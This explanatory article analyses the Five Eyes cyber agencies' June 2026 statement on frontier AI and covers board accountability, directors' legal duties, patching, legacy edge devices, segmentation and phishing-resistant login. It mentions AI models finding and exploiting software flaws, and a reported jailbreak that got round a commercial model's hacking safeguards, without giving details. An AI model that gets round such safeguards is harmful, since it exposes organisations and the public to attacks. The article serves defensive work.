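# What the Five Eyes cyber agencies asked organisations to do in their June 2026 statement on frontier AI

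## The statement, its authors and its list of demands

Five Eyes is an intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each member runs at least one agency that protects the country's computer systems, and these agencies often publish advice together. On 22 June 2026, the heads of six of them published a three-page statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk: why leaders must act now* (Five Eyes, 2026), written more for boards and executives than for technicians. They warned that frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time, is making attacks on computer systems faster and easier, and they urged organisations to strengthen their defences now.

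| Signatory | Agency | Parent body |
|---|---|---|
| Stephanie Crowe | Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) | Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) |
| Rajiv Gupta | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (Cyber Centre) | Communications Security Establishment |
| Catriona Robinson | New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (New Zealand NCSC) | Government Communications Security Bureau |
| Richard Horne | The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (UK NCSC) | Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) |
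| Nick Andersen, acting director | US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Department of Homeland Security |
| David Imbordino | Cybersecurity Directorate | US National Security Agency (NSA) |

Five of the six are part of signals intelligence agencies, which intercept foreign communications and also help to defend their own countries' networks. The sixth, CISA, is a civilian agency that works to make US critical infrastructure more secure. These bodies publish guidance, warn of particular threats and help with serious incidents. In April, Horne said the UK NCSC was handling about four nationally significant incidents a week (Reuters, 2026). Much of what the agencies publish is narrow and technical, such as the joint guidance on securing automatic tank gauges listed on NSA's *News & Highlights* page for 3 June. The statement stands out from this work because it is a general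 appeal to company leaders and carries the names of six agency heads.

The statement is not binding, and it contains no deadline, penalty or means of checking compliance. CISA can issue binding directives to US federal civilian agencies, but this is not one of them. New Zealand's NCSC announced it as *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), and "call to action" describes its status well. The Australian summary, ASD's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), mentions regulatory penalties among the risks to organisations, but those would come from existing laws.

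### What the agencies ask for

The requests come in five blocks:

- Four things for leaders to do: understand and assess risk, readiness and accountability; put foundational security practices first; give cyber security leaders authority and resources; stay engaged as threats and guidance change.
- Three core principles: products that are secure by design and by default, with security built in from the start and safe settings switched on, must become standard practice; defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection, remains essential; and new vulnerabilities will emerge.
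- Five numbered practical actions: (1) reduce the attack surface; (2) speed up patching; (3) deal with legacy systems, old technology that often no longer gets security updates; (4) tighten control over who can log in to what; (5) prepare for incidents before they happen, on the assumption that breaches will occur.
- A call to use AI in defence, to find vulnerabilities earlier, improve software, notice unusual behaviour and respond faster.
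- A closing appeal to leaders across industry, "including vendors", to act now and work together.

Only the five numbered actions come close to being instructions, and the agencies give no figures for any of them. For example, they ask for faster patching without saying how fast. They also acknowledge, in the line introducing the list, that the actions "are not new". The third principle is a forecast. Its phrase "as AI systems evolve" could introduce a warning about flaws in AI products or about flaws that AI will find in ordinary software, though the rest of the text favours the second reading.

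### The basic terms

Most of the list depends on a few security terms, which an invented example can explain. Suppose a freight firm runs a web page where customers upload delivery forms. The software behind the page mistakenly never checks how long a file's name is. If someone uploads a file with a very long name of just the right length, the server runs commands hidden in the name.

The mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its set-up that an attacker can use. A file that reliably triggers the mistake and gives an attacker control of the server is an exploit. Many vulnerabilities never become exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic, describes a vulnerability as only a potential weakness. The researchers found one in a widely used video library that they think would be hard to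 turn into a working attack.

The flaw is a zero-day as long as the maker of the upload software does not know about it or has no fix. The maker then releases a patch, an update that removes the flaw, but the freight firm is still exposed until it installs the patch. In one respect the firm is now worse off than before, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw. Security researchers call a vulnerability that is public but not yet widely patched an N-day.

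Attack surface is a wider idea that covers every point where an outsider could try to get in, including the upload page, the login page that staff use from home, and a warehouse camera that somebody put online years ago and forgot. Disconnecting the camera from the internet shrinks the attack surface even if nobody has found a flaw in the camera.

### Why AI is supposed to make all this urgent

The agencies argue that AI makes vulnerabilities easier to find, which shortens the time between a vulnerability's discovery and its use in an attack. As a result, the assumptions behind organisations' security decisions stop being true. The agencies never quite state these three steps together, but ASD's summary links the last two most directly.

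Horne had already argued for the joint statement's starting point in a piece on the UK NCSC's website. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats* summarises his argument that frontier AI would make software vulnerabilities easier, faster and cheaper to find and exploit. Four days before the joint statement, New Zealand's NCSC told network defenders in *Frontier AI* (2026) that frontier models had already shown they could discover flaws in software products.

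The second step requires more than finding flaws, because a software maker could use AI for that as well as an attacker could, and might find them first. For the interval to shrink, AI also has to speed up the work of turning a flaw into an exploit. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic's previous model was good at finding vulnerabilities but almost never managed to exploit them without help. Its successor, Mythos Preview, often did, including with flaws in the Firefox browser that the next version had already fixed. A firm that has not yet installed a patch is exposed in the same way. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. These results show what the tools can do, but not how much faster real attackers have become, and the six agencies give no measurement of the interval.

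The freight firm illustrates the last step. Suppose its board agreed two years ago to install patches once a quarter, because taking the upload page down loses the firm business and attackers seemed to need more than three months to exploit a new flaw. If attackers now need only a week, that decision has become a bad one, even though the firm hasn't changed anything.

Defenders can use the same AI tools as attackers. The agencies accept this, but they say AI will improve defence "over time", while it is already speeding up threats. Horne thought the longer-term effect could be positive if technology suppliers use AI on their own products. Carlini and colleagues also expect defenders to have the advantage eventually, after a transition that "may be tumultuous". The case for urgency therefore depends on attackers benefiting first, which seems plausible. An attacker needs one flaw in one place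 and can use it the same day, whereas the software's maker has to write and test a patch, and then every organisation that runs the software has to install it. When Anthropic's researchers published their results, over 99% of the vulnerabilities they had found were still unpatched.

### What is "months" away

The statement's most widely repeated line, "The timeline is not years, it is months", is also the easiest to misread. It follows the signatories' claim that frontier models "are anticipated to exceed current industry expectations", transforming both offensive and defensive capabilities. Near the end, they make the milder claim that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months. In both places, they expect a change within months in what attackers and defenders can do or in what organisations can safely assume, but they do not predict an attack.

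Many people will have seen a different claim in the news. Gizmodo's *Top Intel Agencies Say AI-Driven Cyber Catastrophes Are Imminent* is probably the furthest from the statement's text. The title of Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) is hard to reconcile with the agencies' remark that adversaries are already using AI. A CNN report carried by Scripps News said that models able to overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses were months away, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) said that AI "capable of crippling governments and businesses" was close. In The Next Web's *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away*, Stanciuc (2026) gave a timeframe for the public release of dangerous AI, but the agencies wrote nothing about such a release. The AFP report published by The Straits Times as *AI cybersecurity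 risks* (2026) kept closer to the agencies' wording and quoted their sentence about assumptions.

The journalists' mistake is partly understandable. If offensive capabilities do change fundamentally within months, it is reasonable to expect worse attacks afterwards. The sentence is also vague about who is doing the anticipating and what would count as a transformation.

Readers can learn more about how confident the agencies are from earlier documents than from the June statement. The UK NCSC's earlier assessment of AI's effect on the cyber threat up to 2027 used a formal scale that ties phrases such as "realistic possibility" to ranges of probability. Days before the joint statement, Computer Weekly reported the UK NCSC's view that attackers would likely be using AI-enabled capabilities against known vulnerabilities by 2028. The June statement's shorter horizon could also be right, since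 "by 2028" is an outer limit.

The signatories cite no incident, test result or figure to support the prediction, so readers have to take it on their authority. They also name no AI company. They may well have good grounds that they chose not to publish. New Zealand's NCSC disclosed that it has access to frontier models and is working with their providers, but Gizmodo pointed to a report that CISA had gained full access to Anthropic's Mythos only about two weeks earlier.

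Some coverage misidentified the signatories. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* (2026) attributed the statement to the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council. That council exists, but its members oversee intelligence agencies and meet to compare how they do so. Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security lists seven member bodies, and none of the six signatories' agencies is among them. Gizmodo made a smaller error in describing the signatories as "intelligence chiefs of all five countries". They run cyber security agencies and directorates, and most of them answer to an intelligence chief.

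### The weeks before the statement

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that in the company's tests could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release it to the public, but gave access to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services (Schneier on Security, *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, 2026). This scheme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders repair important software before others had similar models. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the project would add about 150 organisations.

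That month Anthropic also released Fable 5, a model for the general public with safeguards against misuse for hacking, while keeping the related Mythos 5 for selected users. Within days, on 12 June, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the country. In response, Anthropic switched them off for all customers. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department issued the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

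The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration, which found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already public and that other available models could also find. It objected that this was no reason to recall a commercial product. The restrictions were still largely in place when the six agencies published their statement on 22 June, so the agencies were urging organisations to use AI in defence while ordinary customers could not use Anthropic's two strongest models. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the administration lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June.

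It is unclear how far these events prompted the statement. Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk* (2026) took it as a sign of growing official concern about Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Officials told Axios that the fast rise of Chinese and Japanese models was another reason for the urgency. This would help explain why the agencies wrote about frontier AI in general and did not mention Anthropic. If several countries will soon have such models, restricting one American company's products gives defenders little extra time, and the freight firm has to fix its upload page whatever the US government decides about Fable.

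## Making boards and executives responsible for cyber risk

The Five Eyes cyber security agencies start with leaders, and call cyber risk "a core business risk and leadership responsibility". This is probably because most of what they ask for costs money or interrupts the business, and IT staff usually can't approve either on their own.

Suppose the IT manager at the invented freight firm wants to install patches every week instead of every quarter, and each installation takes the upload page down for two hours. If the firm treats cyber risk as a technical issue, the IT manager has to persuade the head of sales, and will probably fail because this month's figures show lost bookings but not the break-ins that patching prevented. If the firm treats it as a business risk, the board decides how many bookings to give up for a smaller chance of a break-in. This is usually called setting the firm's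 risk appetite, which in the UK government's *Cyber Governance Code of Practice* (2025) means how much risk an organisation will take to reach its objectives.

The board also decides who pays, for example by charging the downtime to the whole firm instead of to sales. It answers for the result to shareholders, regulators and occasionally a court. However, some of the people a breach harms have no say in these decisions. If thieves copy the customers' delivery forms, the customers bear part of the loss, and a board that weighs only the firm's own losses will spend less on security than its customers would want. The agencies don't resolve this problem, because they appeal mainly to the organisation's own interest in continuity, market confidence and long-term value.

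### The four requests to leaders

The agencies devote one line to each request to leaders. They ask leaders to understand and assess "risk, readiness and accountability". These are separate matters. The freight firm's board might know that its lorries would stop without the booking system, but not whether staff could take bookings by phone for a week, or which director would have to explain the failure.

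Leaders should also put foundational practices first. The freight firm would install patches and close former employees' accounts before buying another monitoring product.

The agencies asked organisations to give cyber security leaders both "authority and resources". A security chief with a generous budget may still lack the authority to disconnect a booking system overnight. Financial firms raised this problem at nine roundtables that Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, and its corporate regulator, ASIC, held in June and July 2026. According to the regulators' *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026), participants warned that a fast-moving incident may leave little time to refer decisions upwards, so boards should settle beforehand who may decide what.

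In *Thought for the week*, a comment on the statement, the lawyer Hengesbaugh recalls a company whose security chief had blocked more outside websites a few months before an attack, which made it harder for the attackers to send stolen data out. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how a modest request for security spending can matter sooner than expected.

Finally, leaders should stay engaged as threats and guidance change. An annual review is too slow for a decision like the freight firm's quarterly patching.

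### Evidence that controls work

The agencies ask more of boards when they write that leaders must be confident that their controls "will perform during a real incident". This appears to conflict with their forecast that breaches will occur, since a breach usually means that at least one control has failed. The two statements are consistent if "perform" applies to the controls as a set, so that when an attacker gets in, the remaining controls limit the damage and help the business recover.

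The agencies do not explain what should make a leader confident, but ASIC had done so six weeks earlier. In its *Open letter to AFS licensees and market participants* (2026), Commissioner Simone Constant told the boards of financial firms not to rely only on assurances. She said they should have evidence from test results, audit findings, lessons from incidents and independent validation. She also wanted boards to receive reports on how well controls work from end to end, "not just activity".

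Backups illustrate the difference. Suppose the freight firm's board has decided that the business can survive 48 hours without its booking system. The IT manager reports that backups ran every night last quarter, which is a report of activity. The board asks for a timed restoration test, so one Saturday a team pretends that attackers have destroyed the booking system and rebuilds it on clean machines, using only the backups.

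| Step in the test | Hours |
|---|---|
| Finding another copy of the key that unlocks the backups, because staff kept the usual one on the "destroyed" system | 5 |
| Copying back 12 terabytes of data at about 110 megabytes a second | 30 |
| Reinstalling software and reconnecting the payment and customs services | 16 |
| Total | 51 |

The nightly reports were accurate, but the firm would still have missed its limit by three hours. The team also discovers that the backups never included the delivery forms that customers upload, so the firm could not have recovered them. The board now has two fixes to decide on. Keeping a copy of the key in a safe costs almost nothing and brings the total down to 46 hours. Backing up the forms costs more, and whether to pay for it depends on the board's risk appetite.

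A planned test on a quiet Saturday is easier than recovering from a real attack, in which the intruders may have damaged the backups as well, but it is still far better evidence than the IT manager's report. Many organisations may have only such a report. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), an official survey by the UK's technology department (DSIT) and interior ministry (the Home Office), found that 88% of businesses had backups of some kind. That figure doesn't show how many had successfully restored data from them, and only 25% of businesses had a formal incident response plan.

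### Where the wording came from

Cyber agencies were asking leaders to take responsibility for cyber risk before the alarm about frontier AI. In March 2024, the US agency CISA and its partners published a fact sheet for executives, CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Cyber Activity* (2024), about the Chinese state-sponsored hacking group Volt Typhoon. In it, they "urge leaders to recognize cyber risk as a core business risk". All six agencies behind the 2026 statement took part.

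| | March 2024 fact sheet | June 2026 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Leaders of critical infrastructure, such as energy, water and transport | Leaders of organisations in general |
| Threat | Volt Typhoon, lodged in US networks so that it could disrupt essential services in a crisis or war | Anyone who uses AI to find and exploit vulnerabilities faster |
| Reasons given | Good governance and national security | Business continuity, market confidence and long-term value |
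| Main requests | Fund and train security teams, keep good logs, rehearse plans, vet suppliers, build a security culture | The four requests to leaders and the five practical actions |

The requests differ partly because the attackers use different methods. Volt Typhoon avoids malicious software and uses functions already built into a system, so defenders have to notice when legitimate tools are used in unusual ways. They need logs (records of who did what and when) to do this, and the 2024 guidance suggested that leaders ask their IT teams which logs they keep. Exposing fewer systems and patching them sooner matters more against attackers who find and exploit flaws quickly.

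The 2024 paper was also more specific in places. For instance, it told leaders to check suppliers for foreign ownership or influence, which the 2026 statement does not. It also asked for audits and independent assessments, so part of the demand for evidence predates 2026. In 2026 the agencies addressed a much wider audience and added the explicit test of a real incident.

In April 2025, 14 months before the joint statement, the UK government published a fuller version of this advice in a voluntary code of 22 actions for the boards of medium and large organisations. Boards should agree who at senior level owns cyber risk, define their risk appetite, require formal reports at least every quarter, and take training themselves. Most of the actions require directors to "gain assurance" of something, which, according to the glossary, often means audits, reviews or validation by a third party. The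 UK government was therefore already advising boards to test whether controls work.

The technology secretary and the security minister repeated this message in a letter to business leaders on 15 April 2026, about a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) asked any board that had not recently discussed cyber risk to do so at its next meeting, and to use the code. They called the subject "not an issue to delegate to your IT team and forget about". Unlike the Five Eyes signatories, they also gave a figure to show the urgency. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously.

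Two weeks after the Five Eyes statement, British ministers turned the advice into a public commitment that organisations can sign, the *Cyber Resilience Pledge*. Signatories promise to carry out every action in the code and to put all their board members through official training within three months. The pledge is voluntary, but it has deadlines, and customers can ask signatories whether they met them.

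### Questions for Australian boards

The most direct follow-up to the statement's leadership demand came from Australia in August 2026. ASD wrote guidance with the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), a body that trains and represents directors. ASD and AICD (2026) gave boards four main questions to put to management:

- How vulnerable is the organisation to AI-enabled attacks?
- Where could minor weaknesses combine into a major incident?
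- Does the organisation have control over its security fundamentals?
- Can it keep operating during a serious incident?

The more detailed questions under these headings include whether the organisation could still detect and respond to attacks that took hours instead of days, and whether it is putting off repairs because a weakness seems minor. Minor weaknesses matter because frontier models can chain several of them into a serious break-in. A firm that ranks its flaws one at a time and leaves the small ones for later will miss this risk. The freight firm's forgotten warehouse camera, for example, might look harmless until an attacker finds that its password also opens a staff account.

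ASD and AICD also advise organisations to reduce their attack surface and deal with vulnerabilities immediately, then turn to legacy systems, access rights and incident plans. They treat using AI for cyber defence as a medium-term priority, although the Five Eyes signatories had told defenders they "must do the same" as adversaries who already use it.

The guidance still contains no figures. Organisations should install patches within "defined risk-based timeframes", which each organisation defines for itself. A manager could also answer most of the questions with a confident yes. APRA and ASIC handled this better in their paper of the same month by listing example questions for boards beside the evidence that would support an answer. For example, a board that asks whether the firm has tested its recovery against faster attacks should expect to see tested backups and proof that staff fix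 vulnerabilities within an acceptable time. APRA and ASIC also listed the Five Eyes statement and the ASD guidance as resources for financial firms, so the statement is a small part of the material that firms use to prepare for their regulators.

### How involved boards are

The UK survey is the best source on board involvement, though its interviews finished in December 2025, before Mythos Preview and the joint statement. DSIT and Home Office statisticians found that 31% of businesses had a board member explicitly responsible for cyber security, up from 27% a year earlier. The figure was 68% for large businesses and 17% in transport and storage, the freight firm's sector. Some smaller businesses have no formal board, which lowers the overall figure.

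The rise followed a long fall, from 38% in 2021. Slaughter and May's *Government publishes the 2025 Cyber Security Breaches Survey* suggested that the fall may have happened because boards came to see cyber security as a matter for every director. That may be true of some boards, but directors can't easily share responsibility for cyber security if nobody reports to them on it. Among medium-sized businesses, the share whose senior managers received an update on cyber security at least once a year fell from 78% to 70% in the latest survey. Large businesses did better, with 81% updating senior managers at least quarterly.

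Every large business surveyed rated cyber security a high priority for its senior managers, yet about a third had no board member responsible for it. The person in charge of cyber security answered for each business, and in a large firm that person may be guessing what the directors think. Only 16% of businesses had heard of the governance code, even when interviewers named it.

None of this shows whether board involvement prevents harm. Large businesses more often have a board member responsible for cyber security, and they also report more breaches than the smallest firms (69% against 42%). Size probably explains much of both, since a large firm is a bigger target and better at noticing attacks. A fair test would compare similar firms over several years. Without one, the case for board responsibility rests mainly on the reasonable argument about who controls money and downtime, not on a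 measured effect.

Participants in the Australian roundtables told APRA and ASIC that directors had become more engaged with the threat from frontier AI. For many of them, the turning point was Anthropic's post about Mythos. People who attend a regulator's event on frontier AI are not a random sample, but their account suggests that boards responded to a demonstration of what a model could do before the agencies' appeal reached them.

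### Whether the statement changes directors' legal position

The statement creates no legal duty. Covington (on Inside Privacy), Alston & Bird and Mishcon de Reya (in *Five Eyes on AIs*, 2026) all described the recommendations to clients without naming a new obligation. Law firms have a commercial reason to point out new liabilities, so their silence is some evidence that the statement creates none.

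The statement could still matter indirectly. Many existing rules require "reasonable" or "appropriate" security, and what is reasonable depends on the known threats and the available defences. Hengesbaugh thinks AI is changing both. Someone suing after a breach could cite the statement to show that the directors had been warned. How much this would help depends on the country.

In the UK, section 174 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to use reasonable care, skill and diligence. WilmerHale's *AI and Directors' Duties* (2026) argues that AI does not create new duties or alter existing ones, but does change the context in which directors carry them out. Gowling WLG believes that following the voluntary governance code helps directors show that they have met the duty. If so, a board that ignored both the code and the June warning would find it harder to defend itself.

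Australian directors have a similar duty of care and diligence, under section 180 of the Corporations Act, and a more active regulator, ASIC. Nine days before the Five Eyes statement, Troup and Townley (2026) told boards in *AI and directors' duties* that they were "on notice" of the expectations in ASIC's May letter. ASIC can take companies to court, which the agencies that signed the statement do not do. In one case, described in *The clock is at a minute to midnight* (Steenkamp, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026), the Federal Court imposed a A$2.5 million penalty on FIIG Securities. The firm's security failures over four years had let thieves take 385 gigabytes of confidential data on some 18,000 clients. The company paid the penalty, which was for breaching the terms of its licence, so the case is not an example of a director's personal liability.

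Steenkamp and colleagues also insist that directors cannot delegate their accountability. Troup and Townley are more precise. They explain that directors may delegate powers but remain responsible for how the delegate uses them, with some protection if they made proper inquiries and had good grounds to think the delegate reliable and competent. The freight firm's directors would have a stronger claim to this protection if they had asked for the restoration test than if they had accepted the report that backups ran every night.

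American directors face less risk of liability. Many large US companies are registered in Delaware, where the Caremark doctrine, named after the case that established it, makes directors liable for oversight failures only if they acted in bad faith. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) explains that directors may be liable if they never set up a reasonable reporting system, or if they had one and consciously ignored it. In August 2026 a Delaware court dismissed a Caremark claim against Boeing's leaders over the door plug that came off one of its jets in flight in January 2024. Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) reports that the judge noted the shareholders' own complaint contained 95 pages about routine board reports and presentations. That record counted against the claim that the board had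 failed in its oversight.

Cyber security cases are at least as hard to win. The Regulatory Review's *Corporate Director Liability in the Era of Cybersecurity Risks* summarises two reasons given by the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen. Fairly minimal board oversight is enough to protect directors, and in most industries weak security does not in itself break US law. A general warning from government agencies is unlikely to change either. A Delaware board might gain protection by discussing the statement and recording the discussion in its minutes, even if the company's backups could not be restored, whereas ASIC wants proof that the controls work.

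Arlen (2025), in *Caremark Liability for Misleading Cybersecurity Disclosure*, proposes a way around the second obstacle. Companies are legally obliged not to mislead customers about the quality of their security, and she argues that the doctrine could push directors to oversee compliance with that obligation. On this view, a company that boasts about its security faces more legal risk than one that says nothing about it. Hengesbaugh similarly advises public companies to review what they tell investors in their annual reports in light of the statement.

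### Boards without technical knowledge

One objection is that most directors know too little about computer security to carry this responsibility. British officials partly accept this. The print version of DSIT's *Cyber Governance Code of Practice* says that limited knowledge, training and time keep boards from engaging more. A director who cannot tell a good answer from a confident one may approve whatever the security chief proposes, which gives the firm little beyond a formal sign-off.

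Directors already oversee work that they could not do themselves, such as tax planning and engineering safety. WilmerHale lawyers read section 174 as requiring directors to have a working understanding of the AI systems their company uses, but not technical expertise. The same standard seems sensible for cyber risk. Any director can assess the result of the restoration test, because it only requires comparing 51 hours with 48.

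A director may not be able to judge whether the test was realistic. The team might have known the date a month ahead, or quietly copied a missing file from the live system. This is why ASIC's request for independent validation matters, but validation costs money. One small health and social care business told the UK survey's interviewers that it couldn't just find "18 grand" for new computer systems. In a firm that size, the director may also look after the computers, so telling them to take responsibility changes very little.

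Lack of time is a weaker excuse, at least in Australia. Troup and Townley report that in a 2026 case about directors' duties, Justice Lee of the Federal Court said directors cannot excuse themselves by saying they receive too much information to cope with. He suggested that new technology might help them digest it, provided they use it openly and on clear principles. For cyber risk, directors can more simply ask for fewer reports of activity and more test results.

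## Limiting what an attacker can reach: exposed systems, legacy systems and access rights

Three of the five practical actions are meant to make it harder for an intruder to get in and to limit what they can reach if they do. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies ask organisations to question whether each system needs an outside connection, and to isolate those that don't. They also ask organisations to deal with unsupported systems, which they call "easy targets", and to limit who can use critical systems, with strong authentication (good proof that users are who they claim to be) and regular reviews of permissions.

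Unlike patches, these measures also help against flaws that nobody has found yet. This matters a good deal if AI finds vulnerabilities faster than organisations can install fixes.

### One break-in from start to finish

Suppose the freight firm's office staff work from home through a VPN gateway, a device at the edge of the office network that gives their laptops an encrypted connection to the firm's systems. The maker stopped issuing security updates for this model two years ago, but the device still works, so nobody has replaced it. An attacker wants the booking database, which holds every customer's addresses, contracts and payment details.

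The attacker scans the internet for this model because a flaw in its login page lets an outsider run commands without logging in. Once in control of the gateway, the attacker copies the passwords that staff type into it. One dispatcher uses the same password for the gateway and the booking system. The office network has no internal divisions, so the attacker can reach every machine on it from the gateway, including the database server. The dispatcher's account can export the whole database because the firm gave it extra rights during a busy Christmas and never removed them.

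| What the attacker does | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the gateway by scanning the internet | Removal | There is no gateway to find |
| Takes control of it through an old flaw | Replacement with a supported model | The firm can install a fix, so the attacker needs a flaw that is still open |
| Explores the office network from the gateway | Isolation of the gateway | The attacker can reach the booking application and nothing else |
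| Logs in with the dispatcher's password | Phishing-resistant login | The password alone is useless |
| Connects to the database server | Segmentation | A firewall blocks every machine except the booking application |
| Exports all the customer records | Fewer permissions | The account can open only the current day's deliveries |

Removing the gateway is the most thorough measure, but the firm would need a replacement. It could move its bookings to a cloud service that staff open in a browser. That service would also have a login page on the internet, so the firm would depend more heavily on its control of accounts.

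The agencies ask for "strong authentication" without saying which kind, and some kinds resist phishing much better than others. Many firms send a code by text message. An attacker can defeat this with a fake login page that passes the victim's password and code to the real page within seconds. Phishing-resistant login prevents this by using a phone or a small security key. When a user first registers the device, it creates two linked numbers, keeps one secret and gives the other to the system. At each login, the system sends a random challenge, and the device uses its secret number to sign the challenge together with the address of the page. The system checks the signature with the number it holds. A signature made for a fake page covers the wrong address, so the attacker can't use it on the real one.

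Even this would not have protected the gateway, because the attacker got in through a software flaw and never logged in. It would help protect the booking system, but only if the firm required it there as well as at the edge of the network. An attacker who has infected the dispatcher's laptop can also wait for a genuine login and then act through the open session. How much the attacker can take then depends on the limits on the dispatcher's account.

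Segmentation means dividing a network so that someone who enters one part cannot freely reach the others. The firm lists the connections its business needs, and a firewall blocks the rest. Dispatchers' laptops need to connect to the booking application, which needs to connect to the database, but no laptop needs a direct connection to the database. An attacker who took over a laptop would therefore have to break into the booking application as well to reach the database.

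Reviewing permissions is tedious. With 40 office staff and 12 systems, the firm has 480 combinations of person and system to check, so it makes sense to start with the few accounts that can export the database or change other people's rights. Tight permissions also get in the way of legitimate work. A dispatcher covering for a colleague at five in the morning may be unable to open yesterday's records. If nobody can grant temporary access at that hour, staff will start sharing the login of someone with wider rights, and the firm will no longer know who did what.

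### Why the agencies call old systems "strategic liabilities"

"Technical debt" is work that an organisation has put off and that usually takes more effort later. The agencies write that unsupported systems are "not just technical debt, they are strategic liabilities". They don't explain the difference, but it may be one of control and scale, as the gateway example suggests. An IT department can carry technical debt for years and choose when to deal with it, but an attacker chooses when to exploit the gateway, and the whole business bears the loss.

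CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet written with the FBI and the UK NCSC, warns that state-backed hackers use unsupported edge devices as entry points to modern, supported systems. Edge devices, such as firewalls, routers and VPN gateways, sit at the boundary of a network, where outsiders can reach them. The freight firm might keep its database server fully up to date and still lose the data through a forgotten edge device.

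AI makes this worse. On 9 April, ASD (2026) pointed out that frontier models find existing vulnerabilities rather than create new ones, and cited Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview had found flaws that survived decades of human review. A product's long record without trouble is therefore weaker evidence of its safety than it used to be. The maker of a supported product can fix a newly found flaw, so the discovery may eventually help defenders, but a flaw in an unsupported product normally stays open for as long as the product is in use. A patch for this year's gateway may even help attackers by revealing a flaw in older models that share some of its code.

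Organisations often have sensible reasons for keeping old systems. The most obvious is cost, as it was for the small care business in the UK survey. In hospitals and factories, the computer is often a small part of a much more expensive machine. A hospital scanner may work well for a decade or more, while the operating system on its control computer goes out of support. The hospital often can't upgrade the computer itself, because the scanner's maker has tested and approved only the original set-up. Replacing the whole scanner to update its software would take money away from patients. A factory may have a controller that runs a production line day and night, and changing it means stopping the line and testing everything again.

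Isolating these machines is usually the realistic option. The hospital can put the scanner in its own part of the network and allow it only to send images to the archive. An attacker who takes over the archive might still reach the scanner, but nobody can reach it directly from the internet, and staff can't open email on it.

The agencies' phrase "easy targets" is too broad to describe all unsupported systems. An unsupported VPN gateway is among the easiest targets, but an unsupported controller with no outside connection is fairly hard to attack from another country. A firm that can afford only one replacement this year should replace the gateway before the old warehouse computer that prints labels.

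### What the agencies had asked for before

CISA had already applied this order of priorities to the US government. On 5 February 2026 it issued Binding Operational Directive 26-02, *Mitigating Risk From End-of-Support Edge Devices*, as WaterISAC's *CISA Releases BOD 26-02* (2026) records. HSToday's *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Strengthen Edge Device Security* describes its aim as driving down "technical debt", the term that the Five Eyes signatories would treat as too mild four months later. The directive binds only federal civilian agencies. Particle.news' *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Replace Unsupported Edge Devices* lists four deadlines, which work out at these dates:

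- early May 2026 for an inventory of unsupported edge devices
- early February 2027 for removing the devices that were already out of support
- early August 2027 for replacing all the unsupported devices that agencies have identified
- early February 2028 for a permanent process to discover such devices.

Agencies must also immediately update any supported device that is running unsupported software, if a supported version exists.

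The inventory comes first because an organisation can't remove a device it has forgotten. In the fact sheet, CISA and its partners urged everyone else to follow the same approach voluntarily. They advised organisations to scan their networks for undocumented devices and to record when support for each one ends. If a firm can't replace a device at once, it should at least install the last update the maker issued. On the freight firm's gateway, that update would fix the flaws known two years ago but none found since.

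This timetable is in some tension with the June statement. When CISA's acting director signed a warning that the timeline was months, federal agencies still had more than seven months to remove their oldest edge devices and over a year to replace the rest. CISA set those deadlines before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and large bodies need time to buy and install equipment. *CISA pushes Federal agencies to retire end-of-support edge devices* (Paganini, 2026) gives the same range of 12 to 18 months. The statement has a much wider scope than the directive, covering unsupported systems of every kind in every sort of organisation, but unlike the directive it gives executives no date for acting on legacy systems.

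Australia's advice of 9 April was closer to the statement in purpose and more detailed. ASD wrote about attack surfaces and also about attack paths, which are the routes an intruder can follow from one system to the next, such as the one from the gateway to the database. It wanted organisations to restrict network access to systems that must stay connected, or to use segmentation. The Five Eyes signatories tell organisations to isolate systems that don't need to be exposed, but they don't mention segmentation by name, and their only advice on protecting systems that do need to be exposed is the login controls.

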